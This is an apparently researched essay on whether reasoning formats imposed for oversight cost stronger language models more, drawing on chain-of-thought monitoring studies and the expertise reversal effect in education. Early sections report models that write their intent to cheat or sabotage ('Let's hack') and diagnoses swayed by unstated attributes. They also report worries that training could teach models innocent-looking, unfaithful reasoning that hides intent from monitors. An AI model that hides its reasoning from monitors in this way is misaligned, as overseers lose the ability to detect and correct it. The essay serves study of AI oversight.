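# Do reasoning formats imposed for oversight help weak AI models and hold back strong ones?

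## What does it mean to impose a reasoning format for the sake of oversight?

An imposed reasoning format is a structure that someone requires a language model to follow when it writes out its reasoning. The requirement can be as simple as a request to number the steps, or as strict as software that stops the model from continuing until each step passes a check. Developers often impose formats so that other programs can read the output. They may also do so for oversight, because a person or a second AI system can only check reasoning that they can follow.

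Researchers don't yet know whether such formats make models worse at their work, or whether the loss grows as models improve. Research on teaching gives one reason to suspect that the loss does grow. Support that helps beginners can stop helping more knowledgeable learners, or even harm them, which educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. If language models behave the same way, a format that reduces performance only slightly today could reduce it much more later, and developers would feel the most pressure to drop the format when their models were strongest.

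### Written reasoning and its readers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text it writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought (CoT). Any model will write one if a user asks it to think step by step, but a reasoning model does so because of its training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes the usual recipe: the model writes a CoT and then an answer, and reinforcement learning rewards it based on the answer. This makes reasoning that leads to right answers more likely. In the pure form of the method, nobody grades the reasoning itself.

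The software that runs these models usually separates the reasoning from the final answer. For example, vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, part of the manual for an open-source program that serves models, describes a different field for each. The reasoning is private in that a customer may never see it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of governance measures that act while a model runs, OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning and withholds the raw text, and some of Anthropic's models omit it by default. A developer can read its own models' raw reasoning, so a format imposed on private reasoning mainly serves the developer's monitors.

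A monitor is a person or a second AI that reads a model's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour. AI does most monitoring at scale. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, and that can block an action before it does harm.

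Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for reading the CoT in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other institutes and universities. They observe that models about to cheat or sabotage a task often say so plainly in their CoT ("Let's hack"), and they give two reasons why a CoT might be informative.

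One reason is necessity. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information flows upwards through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A late layer's result can reach an early layer again only through a token the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the CoT, which serves as working memory. The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason aloud even when they don't need to. Propensity is the less reliable reason, since a model that can reason internally can also write an innocent-looking CoT.

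Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning might make the text less readable as English, rewards applied to the CoT might teach models to write reasoning that looks good, and new architectures might reason in internal states without words. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. But they thought a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning greatly improved a model's alignment. Later findings support the concern that monitorability is fragile. Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2026 that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A month earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that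 models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more intelligent.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the written reasoning. Faithfulness is how closely that reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition that *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work.

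Monitorability always concerns a particular property. Suppose a model has to pick one of many diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, laboratory values, age and sex. Its CoT compares the laboratory values with normal ranges, rules out two conditions and settles on another, all in clear English that any doctor could follow. But the model would have given a different diagnosis if the record had left out the patient's sex, which the CoT never mentions. The CoT is legible, but unfaithful on the point that decided the answer. A monitor can tell from it that the model looked at the laboratory values, but not whether sex swayed the diagnosis.

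Bürger and colleagues measured this kind of omission. They ran a model many times on each case, with and without an attribute such as sex, and compared how often it reached the correct diagnosis. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it. Then the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers the model gave with it present. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a CoT, so that the CoT could not be an after-the-fact rationalization. On a hard diagnosis task, sex influenced at least 19% of such correct responses and a clinical attribute at least 24%, and the CoTs almost never acknowledged either.

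The models in that experiment came from the open Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and a network can take a factor like sex into account in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues expect a CoT to become monitorable when the property being monitored needs many consecutive steps of reasoning, as an elaborate plan to deceive might. Their result is therefore a reason to worry about unstated influences on a model's answers more than about elaborate schemes.

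High legibility scores don't show that a CoT is informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI grader to score CoTs from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. Five reasoning models from 2025 scored between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility on hard problems they had solved. But under the grading rules, a CoT can get full marks for legibility while being uninformative about the answer, and an encoded CoT that no user could read can get full marks for coverage.

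Oversight depends on the reader as much as on the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of AI models some program code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's final answer and the reference answer. The jury labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the models under review, the jury's labels matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 53% of the time. It is unclear whether a better layout of the analysis would have helped a jury that could not judge the content.

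Monitoring also does not require complete faithfulness. Schulz argues that a safety argument needs to guarantee only that the monitor will catch any dangerous reasoning the model does. Irrelevant padding in the CoT and hidden computation on harmless matters do not weaken that argument.

### Four ways to impose structure

The easiest way to impose a format is to ask for it in the prompt, for example by telling the model to number its steps or state all assumptions before calculating. When an ordinary model reasons in its visible answer, the instruction shapes the reasoning, because reasoning and answer are one text. Reasoning models largely fail to follow such instructions in their private chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports on 13 models that were given instructions about their CoT, such as to use only lowercase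 letters or avoid a keyword. The leading models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, often remarking in the CoT that they were failing and then failing again. On *ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark of six kinds of instruction about reasoning, every open model tested complied less than 25% of the time.

Models can fail to follow a requested reasoning format partly because of how they begin their CoT. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B starts its CoT with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, whatever the instruction. Blocking its two usual openers raised its average compliance score from 0.08 to 0.25, and also adding an example to the prompt raised it to 0.49. The much larger GLM-5.2 scored about 0.50 without either change, so prompts alone can influence private reasoning in some models. If researchers ask a reasoning model to use a format and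 its task score does not fall, the model may have ignored the format and reasoned as usual.

A decoding rule leaves the model less choice, because at each token the software blocks every continuation that would break a given grammar. The grammar is most often a JSON schema, which is a list of named fields with a type for each. Whether the rule also applies to private reasoning depends on the software. In Anthropic's Claude models, the grammar constrains the answer but not the thinking, according to the company's guide *Structured outputs*. The guide also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, so customers cannot easily use a schema to extract that reasoning. SGLang, another open-source serving program, exempts private reasoning only if the operator enables an option described in its manual, *Structured outputs for reasoning models*. vLLM also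 lets an operator cap the length of the CoT. When the model reaches the limit, the software forces it to write the marker that ends the reasoning.

Decoding rules are seldom used alone. Anthropic, for example, automatically adds a prompt that explains the expected format to the model, and the prompt and the rule can have separate effects. *The Format Tax* (2026) compares decoding with and without the rule under the same prompt, finds only a small gap, and attributes most of the lost accuracy to the request for a format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports gains from the rule when the prompt matches the expected format, although reasoning inside JSON can do worse than free reasoning.

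A training reward changes the model itself, so that it writes in the wanted form without a reminder. The developer may score only the visible solution, or may score the private reasoning, as Bakker and Anwar (2026) do in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They reward a CoT for carrying information about the model's own output, and they report better monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their CoTs less informative.

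Rewarding a model for how it writes its private reasoning is contentious, because rewards meant to help a monitor can spoil the evidence it relies on. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a CoT to be shorter, or to follow a certain style, may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the CoTs of its frontier reasoning models. Rewarding only the answer also carries some risk, because the same network writes both the CoT and the answer, and habits can carry over from one to the other.

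The remaining way to impose a format is through a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, prompts, steps and checks. A harness can make a coding agent file a plan, change one file at a time and pass a test before continuing. It acts on outputs and actions. vLLM, for example, looks for tool calls only in the answer field and ignores the reasoning field, so a harness that works through those calls doesn't change the wording of the CoT directly. The harness still affects the reasoning indirectly, because it sets how much of the task the model works on at once. A monitor that reads actions may benefit from the smaller steps even if the CoT doesn't help it.

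A format rule on the visible answer should usually hurt a reasoning model's performance less than a rule on its private reasoning, because the model uses the private reasoning as working memory and writes the answer after most of the work is done. But a rule on the answer may also help a monitor less, because an orderly account there can leave out doubts and false starts that the CoT contained. Li and colleagues make a similar point about provider summaries, which can drop hedging and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

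### The hypothesis

For a given model, a given format and a fixed set of tasks:

format cost = score when free − score under the format

Format cost is positive when the format hurts a model's performance and negative when it helps. The weak claim is that format cost rises with model competence. The strong claim is that the cost is negative for weak models and positive for strong ones. The invented scores below, in percentage points, show how the weak claim can hold when the strong one does not.

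| Case | Weak model (free, formatted) | Cost | Strong model (free, formatted) | Cost | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 46 | −6 | 90, 87 | +3 | holds | holds |
| B | 40, 39 | +1 | 90, 85 | +5 | holds | fails |
| C | 40, 48 | −8 | 90, 91 | −1 | holds | fails |
| D | 40, 32 | +8 | 90, 89 | +1 | fails | fails |

Case C satisfies the weak claim but gives a developer no reason to drop the format, which still helps, only less than before. Case B is more awkward for oversight, even though no reversal occurs, because the format already hurts performance in weak models and hurts it more in strong ones. Evidence that a format's effect worsens as models get stronger is therefore not enough to show that it holds strong models back, since the effect could still be positive.

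Case D is a serious rival. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small language models, argues that following a schema can take up a substantial share of the capacity of a model with fewer than three billion parameters, while it may take up only a small fraction of a large model's. If so, formats burden models less as they improve. Both mechanisms could operate at once, because stronger models could find it easier to comply but also lose more by complying. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

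Format cost measures only a format's effect on the score. If a format doubles the length of the CoT but leaves accuracy unchanged, its format cost is zero, even though the developer pays for the extra tokens. The broader term "monitorability tax" includes those tokens, because it covers any capability or computation given up to keep a model monitorable.

A format's effect on a model's score doesn't show whether the format helps a monitor. A template for the diagnosis task with headings for symptoms, laboratory values and conclusion might raise a weak model's score by stopping it from skipping steps. But the template would have no place for the influence of the patient's sex, so it wouldn't help a monitor looking for that influence. Requiring the model to weigh every attribute of the patient in writing might clutter its reasoning and lower its score, yet still give the monitor the information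 it needs, provided that what the model writes is true. The little evidence on how following instructions relates to monitoring is also mixed. Across twelve models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that skill at adding markers to a CoT or changing its style was mostly associated with higher monitorability, whereas skill at keeping things out of it was often associated with lower monitorability.

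## What does research on human learners show about guidance and expertise?

Educational psychologists often study guidance by comparing two ways of teaching the same skill. Some students study worked examples, which are problems with every step of the solution written out, while others try to solve similar problems themselves. Everyone then takes the same test without help, and beginners usually do better if they studied the examples. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect. They first established it with well-structured content, meaning problems with a definite route to a right answer (Renkl, 2023, *Using worked examples for ill structured learning content*).

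That advantage shrinks as students learn more, and in some experiments it becomes a disadvantage. This pattern is called the expertise reversal effect. Researchers have found similar results for other kinds of help, such as explanatory text beside a diagram or definitions printed inside a passage.

### Why help can get in the way

The standard explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which describes how the limits of human memory affect learning. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains the theory in detail. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is attending to, can handle only a few new items at a time and loses them quickly. Long-term memory has no practical limit and stores knowledge as schemas, organized structures that let a person treat many items as one.

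In a problem from an introductory engineering course, students must find the total resistance when a 20-ohm aquarium pump and a 40-ohm light are wired in parallel to a 5-volt battery. The worked solution has three steps: dividing the voltage by each resistance to get the two currents, 0.25 and 0.125 amperes; adding them to get 0.375 amperes; and dividing 5 volts by that total to get about 13.3 ohms.

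A beginner solving this alone must keep two resistances, a voltage and a half-remembered law in mind while trying combinations until something works. The worked example makes this search unnecessary, which would otherwise fill working memory and leave little room for noticing the pattern.

A student who already knows that the reciprocals of parallel resistances add up can write the answer in one line. To follow the three-step version, this student has to match each step to the formula and work out why going through the currents gives the same number. Kalyuga argues that this matching takes up working memory the student could have used to learn something new. The theory calls such wasted effort extraneous load. It affects beginners who have to search for a solution because they get too little guidance, as well as advanced learners whose guidance overlaps with what they know.

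Kalyuga also cites the psychologist Richard Mayer's observation that an expert's own way of understanding a subject may conflict with the one in the teaching materials. This is a bigger problem than overlap, because reconciling two different accounts takes more effort than recognizing the same account twice.

Both explanations assume that learners can't skip the help. An experiment that Kalyuga describes shows why this matters. Yeung and colleagues gave readers a text with unfamiliar words and put the definitions either above the words or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students did better with the glossary. Readers can skip a glossary more easily than definitions placed above the words.

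### Training the same people from novice to expert

Most studies of the effect compare people who know a lot about a topic with people who know little. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller instead followed the same trainees as they improved. They compared two teaching methods while the trainees were new to a task, gave everyone the same intensive training over several weeks, and then compared the methods again. In the best-known of these experiments, apprentices in mechanical trades learned to program relay circuits, which are built from electrically operated switches.

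Researchers usually report such comparisons as an effect size called d:

d = (average score with more support − average score with less support) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. With a d of 0.5, the average student in the higher-scoring group did better than about 69% of the other group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives the effect sizes that Kalyuga lists for the training studies. A positive number means the method with more support did better.

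| More support compared with less support | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples or problem solving, programming relay circuits | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples or problem solving, writing equations for circuits | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Worked examples or free exploration, writing equations for circuits | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Diagram with text or diagram alone, finding faults | 1.89 | −0.88 |
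| Animated diagram with narration or diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |

Neither experiment in the first two rows shows by itself that worked examples were better at first and problem solving was better later. On the programming task, worked examples started with a large advantage and ended with a small one. On the equation task, where the trainees already knew something about the subject, the two methods did about equally well at first, and problem solving did better later. The other three rows are clearer cases of a reversal, because support helped at first and hurt by the end.

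The experiments were small, with 24 apprentices in each of the first two rows. The margin of error there is roughly 0.8 in either direction, so even the −0.75 could reflect a negligible difference. But the experiments followed the same people as they learned, which avoids the problem that experts may also be brighter or more interested than the novices they are compared with. The tasks became more complex from stage to stage, so the trainees' knowledge wasn't the only thing that changed. However, harder tasks should have made guidance more useful, which makes the decline in its benefit more striking.

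### A closer look at one experiment

In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (2006), Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues studied 185 students taking introductory engineering at Arizona State University. A week before the lesson, the students took a 12-point test on basic electricity. Those who scored seven or more formed a high-knowledge group, which averaged 9.78, and the rest formed a low-knowledge group, which averaged 4.53. The researchers then randomly assigned the students within each group to one of three versions of a computer lesson on circuits like the aquarium one.

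In the first version, students studied a worked example and then solved a similar problem. The second version reversed that order. In the third, called fading, the worked examples left out more and more steps for the student to fill in. Every student had 12 steps to solve, so the amount of practice was the same. The final test had four problems that differed from the practice problems only in their cover story (near transfer) and four that required the same laws in a new sequence (far transfer). Each set of four was worth 12 points.

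| Lesson | Near transfer, low knowledge | Near transfer, high knowledge | Far transfer, low knowledge | Far transfer, high knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example first | 11.52 | 11.25 | 5.64 | 9.21 |
| Problem first | 10.76 | 11.84 | 5.10 | 8.63 |
| Fading | 10.93 | 11.67 | 3.70 | 7.97 |

Students with little prior knowledge did best on near transfer when the example came first, and those with more did best when the problem came first. The interaction between knowledge and lesson was statistically significant. The effects in the two groups nearly cancelled out, so the lessons did not differ reliably overall, and an experimenter who ignored prior knowledge would have concluded that the order didn't matter.

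The result is a weak basis for a general rule, though. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum on near transfer, and the two orders differed by only 0.59 of a point out of 12 among high-knowledge students. Far transfer scores had much more room to differ, but the pattern disappeared there. Students who saw the example first scored slightly higher in both knowledge groups, by 0.54 and 0.58 points, and the researchers found no interaction between order and prior knowledge. The follow-up tests on near transfer compared high-knowledge with low-knowledge students within each lesson, but showing that examples hold advanced students back requires comparing the two lessons within the high-knowledge group.

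Kalyuga's review reports a d of 0.33 for the low-knowledge students and −0.37 for the high-knowledge students, using the larger of the two groups' standard deviations as the divisor, a cautious choice. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation, which is more common, gives about 0.43 and −0.51 from the same scores.

### What the pooled evidence shows

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effect sizes from 60 experimental studies with 5,924 participants, according to a summary by The eLearning Coach, a website for course designers. More support improved results by about 0.51 standard deviations for learners with little prior knowledge, but worsened them by about 0.43 standard deviations for learners with more prior knowledge. This means the average knowledgeable learner with more support scored below about two thirds of the knowledgeable learners with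 less.

These averages describe a full reversal, in which support helps one group and harms the other. In a partial reversal, support helps beginners and makes little difference to more advanced learners. Keeping the support then wastes some time but doesn't harm learning, so a teacher who can't tell beginners from advanced students can safely give it to everyone. A partial reversal would be enough for the weak claim about reasoning formats, that their effect on performance worsens as competence rises, but the strong claim needs a full reversal.

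The meta-analysis found that helping beginners had a larger effect than withholding help from experts. Effect sizes also varied with education level and subject, so the two averages don't apply equally to a primary school class and a university course.

Individual studies seldom establish a full reversal as firmly as the average does. In an experiment by Tuovinen and Sweller on learning to use a database program, which Kalyuga's review includes, the effect was 0.91 for novices and −0.31 for more knowledgeable students. The negative effect comes from only 15 students, and Kalyuga reports no difference between the methods for them. Much of the case for harm to experts therefore rests on many small results in the same direction. If researchers were more likely to publish experiments with striking reversals, the average would be too large.

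### Where the reversal is partial or missing

Several studies find that help is less useful for learners who know more, without showing that it becomes harmful. In one of them, the replication study *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, the advantage of worked examples over problem solving declined as prior knowledge rose. Part of the benefit came from students explaining the examples to themselves, and that part vanished among those who knew the most. The results did not show whether problem solving was better for these students or only equally good.

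*Visualizations during arithmetic tasks hamper performance and increase cognitive load in 9-year-olds* found no reason to believe in a reversal. It compared arithmetic tasks that had visual aids with text-only versions, and tested whether the difference between the versions varied between the top and bottom quarters of pupils. One of four measures suggested that it did, but the top pupils averaged 9.0 out of 10 with visual aids and 9.5 with text, so their scores had almost no room to differ. The paper attributes that result to the ceiling. Scores near the maximum are also a problem for the engineering experiment.

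The evidence is also less settled for loosely structured work, such as clinical or legal reasoning, where competent people can reach a defensible answer in different ways. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* advises medical teachers to withdraw support as trainees advance. It cites one study in which extra text alongside animations helped novices but experts did better without it, and another in which seeing correct examples before flawed ones helped novices but had little effect on experts.

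Some research on argumentation has found the opposite. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which worked examples of mathematical argument worked particularly well for students with more prior knowledge, perhaps because these students could tell which parts of an example mattered. It also cites a meta-analysis in which support helped high and low achievers equally. The paper's own experiment, with 68 Chinese fourth-graders learning to argue from evidence about rocks and soil, fits the usual pattern better. Worked examples improved the pupils' arguments more than question prompts did, and they gave more help to pupils who knew less. But each method was used in only one existing class, so other differences between the classes could have contributed.

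Cognitive load theory offers a possible reason for the mixed results in such fields. Two good legal arguments can differ in structure, so someone else's argument may duplicate less of an advanced student's existing schemas. The student would then have less redundant material to process and more to learn.

Whether support helps also depends on the difficulty of the task. In a study by Lee and colleagues that Kalyuga reviews, middle-school students used a simulation of how gases behave. Some saw only words and numbers for temperature and pressure, while others also saw pictures such as burners and weights. When the simulation varied two quantities, the pictures helped students with little science knowledge and hindered those with more. When it varied three at once, the pictures helped both groups. A student can be advanced on one task and a beginner on a harder version of it, so a claim that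 support harms "experts" needs to specify the task.

Studies also differ in which tests show the effect. Reisslein and colleagues found an interaction on near transfer only. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports one for transfer but none for retention. In *Who regulates?*, a study of support in digital learning, prior knowledge changed the effect of support on comprehension, but not on recall or transfer. Studies that use several tests have several chances to find an interaction, and the theory doesn't clearly predict which test should show it.

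Most of these studies concern help with content, such as how to solve an equation or what a word means. Help with planning and checking one's own work may have different effects. In *Prior Knowledge and Integrated Metacognitive Support in Hypermedia Learning*, support that prompted learners to monitor their understanding improved learning outcomes overall. Learners with little prior knowledge shifted from mostly reading to changing strategy after they checked their understanding. Learners with more knowledge already had a settled way of working, which the support strengthened. Such prompts don't duplicate an expert's knowledge of the subject, though they could duplicate the expert's habits.

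### Who counts as an expert

Hardly anyone in these experiments is an expert in the everyday sense. Kalyuga defines expertise narrowly, as the ability to perform fluently in a specific class of tasks, and notes that even preschool children could qualify at paper folding. One typical sign of such expertise is skipping intermediate steps. The high-knowledge engineering students were still taking an introductory course and counted as advanced because they did well on questions such as how much current flows through a lamp. The trained apprentices had practiced a narrow set of tasks for a few weeks.

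In the 2012 experiment on instructional explanations, 93 students read an introduction to statistical data analysis. The researchers created "experts" by randomly assigning some of them a version with added examples and illustrations. Unlike sorting students by a pretest, random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except what they have just read. But the "experts" had only the extra knowledge gained from one better-explained text. A reversal at that level suggests that small gains in knowledge can change which teaching method works best. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how a surgeon or a judge would respond to step-by-step instructions.

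Knowing more is also different from having a larger working memory, whose capacity changes little over time. In a review of research on teaching methods and working memory, *Working Memory and Instructional Fit*, Sana and Fenesi (2025) report that methods designed for students with low capacity, such as structured guidance, don't necessarily hinder students with high capacity. If so, the harm occurs when guidance clashes with specific knowledge the learner already has, and high general ability alone wouldn't cause it. The replication study found something similar for worked examples. The part of their benefit that came through self-explanation also faded as working memory capacity rose, again without clear evidence of harm.

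### Other explanations

The effect could be real even if cognitive load theory explains it wrongly. Part of the evidence for the theory comes from learners' ratings of how difficult the material was. In the training studies with diagrams, trainees who had become more skilled rated the diagram alone as easier to process than the version with added text, and they scored higher with the diagram alone, as the theory predicts. But difficulty ratings measure working memory only indirectly. Learners may call material easy because they have just understood it, or tiring because redundant text bores them. Other measures avoid part of this problem, such as the time readers spent looking at definitions, which Yeung and colleagues recorded.

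Another possible explanation is motivation. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers about the 2025 meta-analysis, draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and in control of what they do. Extra support can make a beginner feel more competent but may make an expert feel less in control. On this account, being told what to do makes the expert do worse, even if reading the instructions takes hardly any effort. The two explanations can also be combined, since Kalyuga thinks the wasted effort may itself discourage learners.

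Another explanation is that less complete materials make knowledgeable people think harder. McNamara and colleagues gave readers science texts that either spelled out the connections between sentences or left them implicit. On questions that required inference or problem solving, readers with little background knowledge did better with the fuller text, and those with more did better with the sparser one. McNamara and colleagues concluded that the gaps had led knowledgeable readers to engage more actively, a useful exercise that the fuller text removed. Kalyuga counts the result as a possible case of expertise reversal, but attributes it to the extra text taking up capacity that the reader needs. On questions about what the text stated, both groups did better with the fuller version, which is some evidence against the idea that extra explanation simply overloads knowledgeable readers.

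The timing of the test may matter too. *After initial acquisition problem solving leads to better long-term performance* reports an experiment in which 166 Dutch fifth-graders either studied examples or solved practice problems. The two groups did equally well five minutes later, but the problem solvers were ahead after a week. Their advantage depended on the delay and did not come from comparing novices with experts. Some of the benefit that advanced learners get from practice may therefore come from remembering the material better. If so, the examples were less helpful for memory rather than harmful.

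### Taking the support away gradually

If support helps at first and hinders later, a teacher can start with full support and gradually remove it. Educational psychologists call this fading, and AI developers have tried versions of it in training models. With the aquarium problem, a student would first see all three steps. In the next problem, the student would do the last step, dividing the voltage by the total current. In the one after that, the student would also do the addition, and eventually the student would solve a whole problem alone. Reisslein and colleagues call this order backward fading. They link it to a theory in which people acquire a skill by imitating examples, then forming rules, then applying those rules with less and less attention.

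In their own experiment, fading worked no better than the other lessons. Low-knowledge students who got faded examples scored 10.93 on near transfer, against 11.52 for those who saw a full example before each problem. The researchers suspected that the steps had disappeared too soon for beginners. In a separate study by Reisslein, which Kalyuga lists, novices did 1.30 standard deviations better with a slow move from examples to problem solving than with a fast one, while more experienced students did 0.47 worse. A fixed schedule will therefore be too fast for some students in a class and too slow for others.

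Adaptive fading tries to solve this by removing worked steps as each student shows understanding. Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010), in *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving*, tested it in a laboratory and in a classroom. They used Cognitive Tutor, a program that sets geometry problems, gives hints and feedback, and estimates what each student knows. One group solved every problem themselves. A second group had worked steps that were removed on a fixed schedule. For a third, the program removed the steps according to how well each student found answers and gave reasons for them. Salden and colleagues concluded that students learned better with adaptive fading than with fixed fading, and better with fixed fading than with problem solving alone.

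The statistics on the team's project page are less decisive about the first of those comparisons. *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, by Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues, describes a laboratory study of this design with 57 German students. The adaptive fading group did better on transfer questions than the other two groups combined, a difference that explained 9% of the variation in scores right after the lesson and 8% later. Because the comparison combines fixed fading with plain problem solving, it can't show how much the adaptive timing added. In the classroom study, with 51 students in Pennsylvania, adaptive fading beat problem solving on a delayed test, with an effect size of d = 0.96. Judging by the degrees of freedom, that result is based on 22 students, and the page gives no direct comparison with fixed fading.

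Other experiments in the project found smaller benefits or none. In one with 50 students, fading produced the same test scores as problem solving in less time. In another with 30, it also improved conceptual understanding. Two more, with 45 and 62 students, found no difference in scores or time, and a classroom study with 104 students found no benefit from showing worked examples as hints. Earlier research had mostly compared worked examples with problem solving without help. Students using Cognitive Tutor can ask for a hint when stuck and get feedback after a mistake, so they have less to gain from help given whether or not they need it.

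## Why might the same reversal occur in language models, and how would one recognise it?

In most of these experiments, students took the final test without help. When researchers measure how much a format lowers a model's performance, the model uses the format during the test, and its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. A format used at run time therefore can't slow a model's learning the way redundant text may slow a student's. It can only affect how well the model does the task at hand, as a beginner's worksheet might affect an experienced accountant who had to fill it in during an exam. Training a model to reason in a set format is closer to instruction because it changes the weights.

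### How far the comparison holds

The analogy is weakest on working memory, because a model can draw on every token in its context window, the text it can process at once. A few redundant lines don't displace earlier ones.

Models have other limits, though, including the length of the context window and the caps operators often set on output tokens. Extra text can also change how a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on mathematics problems shrank by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762, when the input was long. With its reasoning mode off, its responses shrank by only 19%.

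The comparison works better for expertise itself, because some strong models skip intermediate steps, as Kalyuga's experts do. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compares solutions to 77 competition problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both solved. The median solution was 94 tokens long for Sonnet and 665 for Haiku. A format that requires every step would make Sonnet write out many steps it normally skips.

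### What could make the cost rise or fall

At least five mechanisms could link format cost to competence, and they make different predictions.

| Mechanism | As models improve, the cost should | What should reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps use up tokens | rise, as models need fewer steps than the format demands | a higher token limit |
| The prescribed method conflicts with a better learned one | rise, once the model's own method is better | a format that leaves the method open |
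| The format is unlike the text the model learned to reason in | depend on training more than on competence | training on the format |
| The task goes better without verbal steps | rise, as direct answers improve | letting the model answer directly |
| Following the format takes up capacity | fall, as models gain capacity to spare | a simpler format |

According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that the best CoT length shrinks as models become more capable. Extra steps can also lead a model away from a right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checked whether reasoning models had the right answer at successive points in their CoTs. Roughly 100 steps after a model first reached the right answer, the probability that it still had that answer had fallen to about 0.2. But the models wrote those steps freely, and the problems that led to such long CoTs were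 probably the hard ones.

Fan's results count against redundancy as the main cause. Sonnet lost almost no accuracy in the main experiment, even though it had the most compact method and redundancy should therefore have hurt it most. Haiku lost 36 points, mostly because 49% of its responses hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. When the limit was raised to 8,192, its accuracy under the format rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, compared with 88.7% when it reasoned freely. A tight token limit hurts wordy models, which are often the weaker ones.

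A prescribed method can hold a model back if the model would otherwise have used a better one. *The Format Tax* describes a small model, Nemotron 3 Nano, that filled in a table before working through the clues when it answered logic puzzles freely. JSON with a field for reasoning made it work through the clues first, and its score rose. A model that already did so would have had less to gain. The Prompting Inversion study, covered in the next section, reports a reversal under prescribed rules. The effect of a format also depends on the subject. In Fan's experiments, one JSON template raised Haiku's accuracy on law questions by 15 points and lowered it on physics questions by 13. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one suits law, while physics needs a continuous derivation.

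A model's unfamiliarity with a format can be mistaken for expertise reversal. When software enforced an XML grammar on mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt. The newer model had filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. *The Format Tax* suggests that its training in structured output was optimised for JSON and didn't carry over to XML. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a JSON grammar lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points, but lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, by only 1.2.

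### The case for a falling cost

To fill in a JSON template, a model must keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field order while solving the problem, and very small models have trouble with this. In *The Constraint Tax*, enforcing a schema made every output valid but cut the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Part of that loss may have occurred because the schema left no room for reasoning before the answer.

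Fan's main experiment is a better test, because the template had fields for the reasoning as well as the answer. Four models attempted 100 hard competition problems, either reasoning step by step in their own way or filling in JSON fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Free (%) | JSON (%) | Format cost (points) |
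|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 52.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 44.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 34.3 | 28.0 |

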